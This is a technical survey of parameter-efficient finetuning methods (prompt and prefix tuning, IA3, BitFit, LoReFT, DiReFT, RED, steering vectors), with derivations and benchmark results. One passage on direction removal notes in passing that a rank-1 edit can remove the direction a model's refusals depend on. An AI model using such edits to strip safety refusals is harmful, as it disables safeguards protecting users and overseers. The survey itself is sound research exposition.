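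The original accuracy results for adapters are now mostly of historical interest. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, adapters averaged 80.0 with the best adapter size chosen separately for each task, while full finetuning averaged 80.4.

### Prompt tuning and P-tuning

Prompt tuning trains nothing inside the model. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed a matrix $P$ of $p$ trained vectors in front of the matrix $X$ of ordinary token vectors and looked for

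$$\max_{P}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid [P; X]),$$

with the model's parameters $\theta$ frozen. The method trains $pd$ numbers, so five vectors for T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, come to 20,480. For models above a billion parameters, prompt tuning usually trains less than 0.01 per cent of the model's size.

Soft prompts are hard to inspect. Lester and colleagues looked up the words whose vectors were closest to each trained vector and found groups with similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". But the words did not form an intelligible instruction when read in order. A developer who receives a soft prompt therefore has to test the model with it attached to find out what it does.

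Early results on the accuracy of prompt tuning conflict. Lester and colleagues found that it matched full finetuning on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, at 11 billion parameters but fell behind in smaller models. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) reports that prompt tuning did not reach reasonable accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model and a few dozen examples per task. Scores fluctuated widely during training, which suggests that optimization problems were at least part of the cause.

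*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-tuning, which also trains input vectors but places them among the ordinary tokens, in a pattern that a person designs, instead of all in front. As Lester and colleagues point out, P-tuning reached its SuperGLUE scores by training the model's weights as well, so those scores don't show how well it works with a frozen model.

### Prefix tuning

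In attention, each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output at a position is a weighted sum of the values, and the dot products of that position's query with the keys determine the weights. Prefix tuning adds $p$ trained key-value pairs to every layer, which all the text tokens can attend to. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that training these keys and values directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix and a large feedforward network that converted it into the prefix. After training, they needed to keep only the prefix.

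Adding a prefix has a simple effect on the output of attention. If $o$ is the original output for a query $q$, and $o_P$ is the output that the query would get from the prefix alone, the new output is

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{prefix}} e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{i \in \text{prefix}} e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}},$$

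where $d_k$ is the length of a key. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) uses this form to compare prefix tuning with adapters, since both add a learned vector to something the model has already computed.

The formula also shows that, within one layer, a prefix can draw attention away from the text but can't change the relative weights of the words in it. Suppose the word "it" gives weight 0.8 to "chicken" and 0.2 to "road". If a prefix takes half of the total weight, these fall to 0.4 and 0.1, which is still a ratio of four to one. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) credits Petrov and colleagues (2023) with showing that a prefix can only bias the output of an attention layer.

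This limit is weaker in a deep model. The prefix changes the first layer's output, so the next layer computes different queries and keys, and the preference can shift there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found in experiments that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably and still performed badly. It attributes the poor performance to the balance in $\lambda$ instead. With a long text and a short prefix, $\lambda$ is small and the prefix has little effect, while a long prefix draws attention away from the text. This would fit Li and Liang's finding that accuracy rose with prefix length only up to a point, about 10 vectors for describing tables and 200 for summarizing news. Li and Liang suspected overfitting, because longer prefixes kept lowering the training loss.

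A soft prompt is more restricted than a prefix of the same length. Both supply keys and values at every layer, but the frozen model computes the soft prompt's from trained input vectors, so training can't choose them freely. Li and Liang compared the two with GPT-2 medium on generating restaurant descriptions. Training only input vectors reached at most 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 69.7 for a full prefix.

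### What trained vectors cannot teach

Soft prompts and prefixes do not act directly on the feedforward networks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that researchers often conjecture that a model stores facts in these networks. This raises the question of whether soft prompts and prefixes can teach a model anything new or only elicit what it has already learned.

Theoretical work points to limits on prompt tuning. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under some assumptions about the weights, a one-layer transformer cannot memorize a certain tiny dataset by prompt tuning, however many vectors are trained. Two of the examples share a token, and the outputs a prompt can produce for that token are too closely related across the two examples to match both targets. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein,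 Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. In this account, even the best possible prompt fails on some tasks, and only training the weights can overcome that.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) offers some experimental support. Its prefixes worked well on a pretrained GPT-2, but on a GPT-2 with random weights they barely beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Separate classifiers trained on the random model's representations did better than the prefixes. The prefixes seem to have depended heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

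### Context, computation and merging

Trained vectors occupy positions that text could otherwise use. This was a serious objection in 2021, when a hundred of them took up 5 per cent of GPT-3's 2,048-token window, but they take up only 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-token window.

Prefixes and soft prompts also need memory and computation. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, a prefix of 100 positions has 26 million numbers, or 52 MB in 16-bit precision. A soft prompt of the same length has only 409,600 trained numbers, but the model computes just as many keys and values from them. If each position attends only to earlier ones, the server can compute these keys and values once and store them, because they don't depend on the text that follows. Attention at every new token still has to cover 100 more positions. *Train More Parameters But Mind Their Placement* (2024)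 lists slower inference as a drawback of prefixes, while Li and Liang found that longer prefixes had a negligible effect on speed, since a graphics card processes all the positions in parallel. Li and Liang's measurement is the better guide for short prefixes.

A developer can't remove this overhead by merging the prefix into the weights. The share $\lambda$ depends on the query and on every key in the text, so the correction to a token varies with the sentence it appears in, whereas a merged weight change adds the same correction whenever the input vector is the same. A prefix also can't reproduce the original model exactly, because the exponentials are always positive, and so even a prefix whose values are all zero multiplies the original output by $1-\lambda$. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) accordingly class prefix tuning as an extension of the network rather than a change to its weights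 in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5.

### IA3: learned scaling

IA3, which Liu, Tam and colleagues designed for small datasets, multiplies vectors inside the model entry by entry. Each layer gets three trained vectors, for the keys, the values and the inner activations of the feedforward network:

$$k = l_k \odot (W_K x), \qquad v = l_v \odot (W_V x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\big(l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1 x)\big).$$

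Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ is the network's own nonlinear function. All three vectors start as ones, so the model is unchanged at first. IA3 can scale each entry of an activation up or down, but it can't mix entries as LoRA does. Scaling the keys can still change which tokens a query attends to most within a single layer, because it changes how much each entry contributes to the dot product.

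Unlike a prefix, the scaling merges into the weights, because

$$l \odot (Wx) = \big(\operatorname{diag}(l)\,W\big)x.$$

If $W$ has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, the input $x$ is $(1, 1)$ and $l = (2,\ 0.5)$, then $Wx$ is $(3, 7)$, and scaling it by $l$ gives $(6,\ 3.5)$. Multiplying the rows of $W$ by 2 and 0.5 first gives a matrix with rows $(2, 4)$ and $(1.5,\ 2)$, which also turns $(1, 1)$ into $(6,\ 3.5)$. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods, mistakenly states that the feedforward vector $l_{\text{ff}}$ still leaves some overhead. The nonlinear function may prevent a developer from merging $l_{\text{ff}}$ into $W_1$, but $W_2$ comes straight after the scaling, so multiplying its columns by the entries of $l_{\text{ff}}$ has the same effect.

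As with LoRA, a hosting provider can leave the vectors unmerged and apply each customer's vectors to that customer's requests. For the 11-billion-parameter T0 model, the vectors take up 4.2 MB per task, about 0.01 per cent of the model's size.

With 20 to 70 training examples per task, the 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 64.6 per cent when finetuned with IA3 and 63.3 per cent with full finetuning. None of the nine other PEFT methods in the comparison beat full finetuning. IA3's advantage doesn't seem to carry over to larger datasets. In *RoSA* (2024), which presents a competing method, IA3 did much worse than LoRA on mathematics problems and database queries, probably because it has too few parameters to fit them.

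### BitFit: training only the biases

Many linear layers compute $Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is a vector that doesn't depend on the input. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, froze every matrix and trained only the biases, along with a final classification layer. For attention, this means training the three vectors $b$ in

$$q = W_q x + b_q, \qquad k = W_k x + b_k, \qquad v = W_v x + b_v.$$

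Because attention weights sum to one, changing the value bias by $\Delta b_v$ adds exactly $\Delta b_v$ to the output of attention whatever the text, much like a steering vector. Changing the query bias alters which keys attract attention. The key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount, $q \cdot b_k$, to the score of every position, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that training left the key biases unchanged.

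BitFit trains biases that are already part of the model, so there is nothing to merge after training. These biases make up 0.08 to 0.09 per cent of BERT's parameters. On GLUE with BERT-base, BitFit averaged 82.4 and full finetuning 82.3, while training an equally large random selection of parameters gave 78.5. Full finetuning did better than BitFit when there was more training data. Llama models have no biases in the corresponding layers, so a developer would have to add them before using BitFit.

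### The methods side by side

The shares in the table come from different models, so they are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. Lester and colleagues give the range for prefix tuning, which applies to T5 models and excludes the helper network used in training.

| Method | What is trained | Typical share of parameters | Mergeable | Cost at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter | Two thin matrices around a nonlinear function, usually twice per layer | 0.5–8% | No | Extra steps in every layer |
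| Prompt tuning | Vectors in front of the input | Under 0.01% above a billion parameters | No | Context positions and extra attention |
| P-tuning | Vectors among the input tokens | Depends on the number of vectors; 100% if the weights are trained too | No | Context positions and extra attention |
| Prefix tuning | Keys and values in every layer | 0.1–1% | No | Stored keys and values, and extra attention |
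| IA3 | Scaling vectors for keys, values and feedforward activations | 0.01–0.02% | Yes | None once merged |
| BitFit | Bias terms | 0.08–0.09% in BERT | Already part of the weights | None |

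## ReFT: learning an edit to the hidden representations

BitFit can add a trained vector to the output of attention, but the vector is the same at every position in every text. ReFT learns an edit that depends on the representation it changes and is applied at tokens the developer chooses. The method grew out of an experiment that interpretability researchers use to study what hidden representations encode.

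### Swapping part of a representation

The experiment, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on the base but replaces one hidden representation with the one the model computes for the source. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, that supports the hypothesis.

Swapping individual entries of a vector often fails, because one piece of information can be spread over many entries. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its hidden representation is

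$$h = (0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2,\;\; 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2),$$

and its answer is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. For the base $(0, 1)$, $h$ is $(-0.34,\ 0.94)$ and the sum is −1.2, so the answer is "false". For the source $(1, 1)$, $h$ is $(0.60,\ 1.28)$ and the sum is 0.08, so the answer is "true".

Suppose a researcher wants to transfer only the value of $x_1$ from the source to the base. Both inputs would then count as 1, and the answer should become "true". Replacing $h_1$ gives $(0.60,\ 0.94)$ and a sum of −0.26, which is still "false", because $h_1$ mixes the two inputs. The value of $x_1$ lies along a slanted direction, $R = (0.94\;\;0.34)$, and multiplying $R$ by $h$ recovers it. A distributed interchange intervention swaps the values along such directions and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

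$$\mathrm{DII}(h_{\text{base}}, h_{\text{source}}, R) = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}(Rh_{\text{source}} - Rh_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $Rh_{\text{source}}$ is 1 and $Rh_{\text{base}}$ is 0, so the intervention adds $(0.94,\ 0.34)$ to the base. The result is $(0.60,\ 1.28)$, and the answer becomes "true", as predicted.

In a real model nobody knows $R$ in advance, so Geiger and colleagues freeze the model and train $R$ by gradient descent until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. They call this distributed alignment search. In one test, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either equal within both pairs or unequal within both. Swaps in the learned subspaces had the predicted effect up to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best groups of individual neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the same intervention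 to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA.

A high score shows that a subspace controls the output, but the subspace may not encode what the researcher thinks. In a BERT model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but it mostly stored the identities of the two words. The search could even raise the score on an untrained network with random weights if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. These problems are serious for interpreting a model, but less so for finetuning it, which only needs control over the output.

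### LoReFT and DiReFT

LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT, keeps the formula for the swap but needs no source input. Wu and colleagues replace the borrowed value $Rh_{\text{source}}$ with a learned one, $Wh + b$:

$$\Phi_{\text{LoReFT}}(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

$R$ and $W$ are $r \times d$ matrices, and $b$ is a vector of $r$ numbers. The rows of $R$ are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the formula by $R$ shows what this achieves:

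$$R\,\Phi_{\text{LoReFT}}(h) = Rh + (Wh + b - Rh) = Wh + b.$$

The edit replaces the coordinates of $h$ in the subspace spanned by the rows of $R$ with $Wh + b$, and leaves the component of $h$ perpendicular to that subspace unchanged.

For example, take $h = (2, 1, -1)$ and a rank-1 edit with $R = (1\;\;0\;\;0)$, $W = (0\;\;1\;\;0)$ and $b = 4$. $R$ selects the first coordinate, so $Rh = 2$. $W$ selects the second coordinate, so $Wh + b = 1 + 4 = 5$. The difference is 3, and adding it to the first coordinate gives $(5, 1, -1)$.

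DiReFT drops both the subtraction and the requirement that the rows be orthonormal:

$$\Phi_{\text{DiReFT}}(h) = h + W_2^{\top}(W_1h + b).$$

With $W_2 = (1\;\;0\;\;0)$, $W_1 = (0\;\;1\;\;0)$ and $b = 4$, DiReFT adds 5 to the first coordinate instead of setting it to 5, giving $(7, 1, -1)$. If the first coordinate had been 10, LoReFT would still have returned $(5, 1, -1)$, and DiReFT $(15, 1, -1)$. Apart from the constant $b$, the DiReFT edit has the same form as LoRA's low-rank product, and Wu and colleagues describe it as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations.

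LoReFT and DiReFT can learn exactly the same edits, even though one overwrites and the other adds. Every LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with $W_2 = R$ and $W_1 = W - R$. In the example, $W_1 = (-1\;\;1\;\;0)$ makes DiReFT return $(5, 1, -1)$ too. Conversely, any DiReFT edit moves $h$ within a subspace of at most $r$ dimensions. LoReFT can produce the same movement with an orthonormal basis of that subspace as $R$ and suitable values of $W$ and $b$. Any difference in their results must therefore come from training.

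Wu and colleagues' ablations, which removed parts of the formula one at a time, fit this. They finetuned LLaMA-7B on arithmetic problems, where LoReFT averaged 42.6 per cent. It scored 42.9 without the subtraction and 42.4 without orthonormal rows, and both differences are within the variation between runs. DiReFT, which lacks both parts, scored 40.6, but its training settings also differed, so the missing parts may not explain the whole gap. Removing $Wh$ lowered the score further, to 37.1, because the edit then writes the same value regardless of the text. DiReFT trains faster than LoReFT because the program doesn't have to keep $R$ orthonormal at every step.

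Because the rows of $R$ are perpendicular, a developer can also train different rows for different purposes. In a rank-8 LoReFT, Wu and colleagues trained four rows to complete sentences in German and the other four to follow instructions in English. With all eight active, the model answered English questions in German. They report only a couple of sample answers, so we don't know how reliably this works.

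### Function, positions and layer

The edit function is one component of what Wu and colleagues call an intervention. The others are a set $P$ of token positions and a layer $\ell$. If $h_{\ell,i}$ is the hidden representation of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the intervention computes

$$h_{\ell,i} \leftarrow \begin{cases}\Phi(h_{\ell,i}) & \text{if } i \in P,\\ h_{\ell,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

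The model applies each intervention as soon as layer $\ell$ has finished, so every later layer computes from the edited vector. A ReFT method is a set of interventions, each with its own parameters. Two interventions in the same layer may not share a position, so each vector receives at most one edit.

Wu and colleagues edit the hidden representations of the first few and last few prompt tokens, but not those of generated tokens. If a prompt is too short for both groups, they split its tokens between the two ends, so a prompt of five tokens gets two edits at the start and three at the end. Editing several positions always worked better than editing one, but editing too many slowed training.

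Editing the representations of a prompt's first tokens has a different effect from editing those of its last tokens. In a left-to-right model, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt opens with the same template, an edit to the template's tokens has the same result each time. It acts much like a trained prefix but takes up no extra positions. The representations of the last tokens depend on the whole prompt, so an edit to them can vary with the request. The model also uses the very last token's representation to predict the first token of the answer.

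Editing the hidden representation of a prompt token can influence the whole reply through attention. The edit changes the token's keys and values in every later layer, and the model stores these and reuses them as it generates text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that ReFT works mainly this way. Stanford NLP, the research group that developed ReFT, had not expected edits to the prompt alone to control long replies.

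A memorization experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how far the influence can reach. They trained a rank-1 edit without $Wh$ at one layer, on the last token of a short prompt. With only 4,097 parameters in LLaMA-7B, the edit made the model reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake for most choices of layer. With random tokens, the method worked only for sequences of up to 128 tokens. Since the book was very probably in the model's pretraining data, the edit seems mostly to have selected a text that the model had already memorized.

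Bao and colleagues compared which prompt positions to edit, using steering vectors rather than LoReFT. They trained the vectors to make a model bring up a given concept, and scored the replies from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. On Qwen2.5-32B, editing the first four prompt tokens scored 0.94, the last four 1.08, and the first two plus the last two 1.16. Editing the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but made the replies worse, and scored only 0.88. The prompts averaged 13 tokens, so the best choice for a long document could well be different.

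### The training loss

For text generation, ReFT uses the ordinary finetuning loss, computed from the edited model's probabilities. Gradient descent changes only the parameters of the edit functions, which for LoReFT are $R$, $W$ and $b$. For classification, Wu and colleagues also train a small output layer that turns the first token's final representation into a label.

To compute the gradients, the training program must backpropagate through the frozen layers, but only down to the lowest edited one. Editing only layer 15, for example, avoids the backward pass through the layers below it. Editing every layer, which Wu and colleagues recommend as a starting point, doesn't reduce this computation.

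Unlike distributed alignment search, this training uses no hypothesis about what the subspace encodes and simply adjusts $R$ to lower the loss. Wu and colleagues call ReFT more interpretable than existing PEFT methods. It does show exactly where a change acts, but a developer still has to find out what the learned subspace means. The loss also includes nothing to protect refusals unless the developer adds a term for them.

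### Counting the parameters

$R$ and $W$ have $rd$ entries each and $b$ has $r$, so one LoReFT function has $2rd + r$ parameters. At rank 8 and a width of 4,096, that is 65,544 parameters, eight more than a rank-8 LoRA pair for a square matrix of that width. ReFT has fewer parameters overall because it needs one function per layer, while LoRA usually adapts several matrices in each layer, often at a higher rank.

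Rank 8 in all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B gives 2,097,408 trained parameters out of about 6.7 billion, which matches the 0.031 per cent that Wu and colleagues report. Rank 32 in eight layers, which they also tried, would give the same number. Their LLaMA-13B results, which used the same settings, show that the reported figures are for rank 8 in all layers. They report 0.025 per cent for that model, which matches rank 8 in all 40 layers, while rank 32 in eight layers would give 0.020 per cent. The LoRA adapter in their comparison trained 0.826 per cent of LLaMA-7B, about 27 times as much as LoReFT.

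These counts assume tied parameters, where all edited positions in a layer share one function. Under the formal definition, untied parameters give every position its own function, so the count grows with the number of positions. The reported numbers instead suggest two functions per layer, one for the first positions and another for the last. This fits Wu and colleagues' statement that tying halves the parameter count. They also tested untied rank-1 edits in all 12 layers of RoBERTa-base, a small model of width 768, editing only the start of the text, at 1 to 11 positions depending on the task. For every task they report a parameter count equal to 0.015 per cent of the model's 125 million, which matches a single function of 1,537 parameters per layer, or 18,444 parameters over 12 layers.

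The instruction-following run that Stanford NLP describes used rank 4 in four layers of Llama-2 7B and trained 262,000 parameters. This fits the same pattern, since two functions per layer with 32,772 parameters each come to 262,176. Wu and colleagues advise tying the weights wherever possible, because it can also improve the results.

### Why the edit stays outside the weights

Unlike a merged weight change, which acts on every token, a ReFT edit acts on only a few. Changing layer 16's matrices to imitate an edit to the last prompt token would also alter how that layer processes the rest of the prompt and every generated token.

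Even an edit at every position usually couldn't be merged into the model's weights, because LoReFT changes the whole residual stream, which has no weights of its own. The exception is adding a fixed vector at every position, because a bias in the layer's output can do the same.

ReFT adds very little computation. One rank-8 edit at a width of 4,096 takes about 98,000 multiply-adds. Editing a token in all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B takes about 3 million, or 0.05 per cent of the roughly 6.7 billion the model needs to process that token. ReFT doesn't edit generated tokens, so the extra work doesn't grow with the length of the reply. If the number of edited positions is fixed, it doesn't grow with the length of the prompt either.

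Wu and colleagues measured the delay that LoReFT edits add by generating 256 tokens with LLaMA-7B, with and without untrained edits. Rank-8 edits to the last prompt token in ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to the whole reply. These edits run only on the prompt, whereas bottleneck adapters usually run again for every generated token.

The larger drawback is that software running the model has to interrupt the computation at the chosen layers and keep track of token positions. Wu and colleagues found that existing PEFT libraries didn't support this, so they released their own, pyreft. But anyone who receives the model can inspect or remove the edit, as with an unmerged LoRA adapter.

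### Steering vectors and RED

The definition of an intervention does not require the function to be low in rank, or even trained. It therefore covers several older methods.

Activation addition, a steering method from 2023, runs the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one hidden representation from the other to get a steering vector $a$. It then adds $a$, multiplied by a constant $c$, at every position in one layer. This is a rank-1 DiReFT edit with $W_1 = 0$, $W_2 = a^{\top}$ and $b = c$. LoReFT also adds the same vector to every representation when $W = R$, because $Wh$ and $Rh$ cancel and leave $h + R^{\top}b$. With other values of $W$, LoReFT can change each representation differently.

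A related method removes a direction instead of adding one, by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $a$. This is LoReFT with $R = a^{\top}/\lVert a \rVert$ and with $W$ and $b$ set to zero. For $h = (2, 1, -1)$ and $a = (1, 0, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1, -1)$. A rank-1 edit can therefore remove a known direction that a model's refusals depend on.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of ReFT, introduced RED, short for representation editing, in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*. RED learns a scaling vector $s$ and a bias vector $b$ for each layer:

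$$\Phi_{\text{RED}}(h) = s \odot h + b.$$

Training starts with $s$ set to all ones and $b$ to all zeros, so the model is unchanged at first. For LLaMA-2 7B, RED trains two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, a total of 262,144 parameters. RED has no rank to choose, which was one of its developers' aims. It fits the general definition of ReFT but is not a special case of LoReFT, because scaling every entry separately can change $h$ in all $d$ directions at once.

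| Method | Edit to $h$ | Positions | What training learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | $h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$ | First and last prompt tokens | $R$, $W$, $b$ |
| DiReFT | $h + W_2^{\top}(W_1h + b)$ | First and last prompt tokens | $W_1$, $W_2$, $b$ |
| Activation addition | $h + c\,a$ | All | Nothing |
| Removing a direction | $h - \frac{a \cdot h}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a$ | Chosen by the researcher | Nothing |
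| RED | $s \odot h + b$ | All, including generated tokens | $s$, $b$ |

RED edits the output of the feedforward network. If it does so before the layer adds that output to the residual stream, a developer can merge the scaling into the network's last matrix, as with IA3, and add $b$ as a bias. The ReFT paper favors classing RED as an adapter because it acts at every position.

The choice of positions can matter a great deal even when the edit function stays the same. Bao and colleagues trained fixed steering vectors that were added either at every position or at only four prompt tokens, and tested the steered models on school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97 per cent of them without steering, 78 per cent with the prompt-only vectors and 7 per cent with the vectors added at every position. Some loss is expected because the steered model has to work an unrelated concept into its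 answers, but asking for the concept in the prompt left accuracy at 93 per cent.

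## How well ReFT performs

The main evidence on ReFT's accuracy comes from the 2024 paper that introduced it, in which Wu and colleagues tested LoReFT and DiReFT on more than 20 datasets, with models from RoBERTa-base to LLaMA-13B. LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions and on following instructions, but did worse on arithmetic problems that need a worked solution. Later research has confirmed the weakness in mathematics, and newer steering vectors outperform LoReFT at making a model bring up a chosen concept.

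### The 2024 experiments

For the commonsense test, Wu and colleagues finetuned four LLaMA models on about 170,000 examples pooled from eight datasets. The questions covered topics such as everyday physics, social situations and school science, and the models had to choose the right option without reasoning first. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2 per cent, DoRA 78.1 and LoRA 74.7, although LoReFT trained about a 27th as many parameters as LoRA.

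| Test and model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 | DoRA, 78.1 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 80.5 | DoRA, 81.5 |
| Commonsense, Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 80.9 | 77.6 | DoRA at half rank, 80.5 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 | DoRA, 85.2 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 | Bottleneck adapter, 46.4 |
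| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 | Bottleneck adapter, 50.2 |
| Instructions, Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 | RED, 81.7 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | Full finetuning, 85.6 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | Full finetuning, 88.6 |

About half of LoReFT's lead over DoRA on LLaMA-7B comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. LoReFT scored 93.1 on HellaSwag and DoRA scored 84.8. Across the other seven datasets, the lead averages only 1.2 points. The lead is more even on Llama-3 8B, where LoReFT beats DoRA on all eight datasets by between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

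To test instruction following, Wu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of highly rated chatbot replies. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It chose the LoReFT model's replies 85.60 per cent of the time, compared with 80.93 per cent for full finetuning. LoReFT reached 81.91 per cent with only 1,000 training examples, a 64th of the data. Llama-2 Chat 7B, Meta's own instruction-following version of the model, scored only 71.40 per cent. A thousand examples are unlikely to have produced a more capable assistant than Meta's training did, so the score probably depends a good deal on the style of the replies.

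On GLUE, LoReFT scored about the same as other PEFT methods on average, but it trailed LoRA on the three tasks with the largest validation sets, for both sizes of RoBERTa. On one of these, MNLI, LoReFT scored 83.1 with RoBERTa-base and LoRA scored 86.6, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. LoReFT made up some of the difference on RTE, a small dataset where scores vary by almost 3 points between runs. It trained only about 18,000 parameters in RoBERTa-base, which may be too few to make full use of a large dataset.

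### Why arithmetic is harder

In the arithmetic test, the models learned from word problems with step-by-step solutions written by a language model, and only their final answers were scored. LoReFT's average on LLaMA-7B was 4.3 points below LoRA's. The gap was widest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where LoReFT solved 26.0 per cent and LoRA 37.5. LoReFT did slightly better on AQuA, but that means little because both methods scored close to 20 per cent, about what random guessing among the five options would give. On LLaMA-13B the averages differed by only 1.5 points, though LoRA still led by more than 9 points on GSM8K.

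Wu and colleagues suggest that the edit loses influence as the answer gets longer, since it acts only on the prompt. They also note that the problems are harder. The loss of influence can't limit all long answers, because LoReFT did well at following instructions, and a single edit made LLaMA-7B recite 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Still, reciting a memorized book is much easier than working out a new solution, where one wrong step can make the rest wrong.

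Later experiments allow a better test of the explanation. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) finetuned five newer models on 5,000 examples each. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of word problems after training on the arithmetic collection that Wu and colleagues used. BREP is Liang and colleagues' method.

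| Model | Before finetuning | LoRA | LoReFT | RED | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 84.8 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 91.4 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8 | 92.7 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 90.7 | 93.5 |

LoReFT left all five models worse than they were before finetuning. If the effect of its edits had only faded, the models would have drifted back towards their original accuracy, so the edits seem to have done harm. RED also made every model worse, even though it edits every generated token and so its effect cannot fade. RED beat LoReFT on all five models, so fading may have contributed to LoReFT's poor results, but the two methods also use different edit functions, which could explain the gap.

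These models were already good at such problems, and even LoRA changed their scores by less than a point. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much each method damages a model's existing ability, while the 2024 test measured how much a weaker model could learn. Lower scores can also come from the training data. When Liang and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on harder mathematics, its average on competition problems fell from 68.7 to 52.6 per cent with LoRA and to 42.6 with LoReFT.

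Liang and colleagues blame bad opening steps and disturbed representations of numbers. To test the openings, they took the first part of a finetuned model's solution to each of 100 GSM8K problems and had the original model finish it. It did slightly worse than when it started from scratch, and its results got worse as the openings got longer.

For the numbers, they trained a linear probe, a simple function that predicts a number's value from the hidden representation. They then pushed representations along the probe's direction while the model did four-digit additions. Pushes above a certain strength caused more than 5 additional errors per 1,000 sums, and over 1,000 of the finetuned model's edits were stronger than that. But the researchers attributed only 21 of the model's mistakes (18.4 per cent) to confused or forgotten numbers. Both diagnoses used an edit that scales and shifts the representation,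 like RED's, so they may not explain LoReFT's failures.

BREP trains on only the first part of each solution, limits the size of the added vector and edits only the first few generated tokens. On Llama-3 8B Instruct, continuing the edits through the whole answer lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.8 to 80.4 per cent. This suggests that fading is not the main problem, because editing for longer should then have helped.

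Long prompts seem to weaken prompt-only edits in smaller models. Bao and colleagues also scored concept steering in their school mathematics test, where prompts were about 1,000 tokens long. On Gemma-2 9B, vectors added to four prompt tokens scored 0.49 out of 2, while those added at every position scored 0.64. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vectors did better, scoring 1.04 against 0.75.

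### Copied baselines and independent tests

Wu and colleagues copied nearly all the scores for rival methods from earlier papers. The commonsense scores came from the DoRA paper, the arithmetic scores from an older comparison of adapters, and most of the others from the paper on RED. LoReFT could therefore look better than it is if its developers tuned it more carefully than earlier researchers tuned LoRA.

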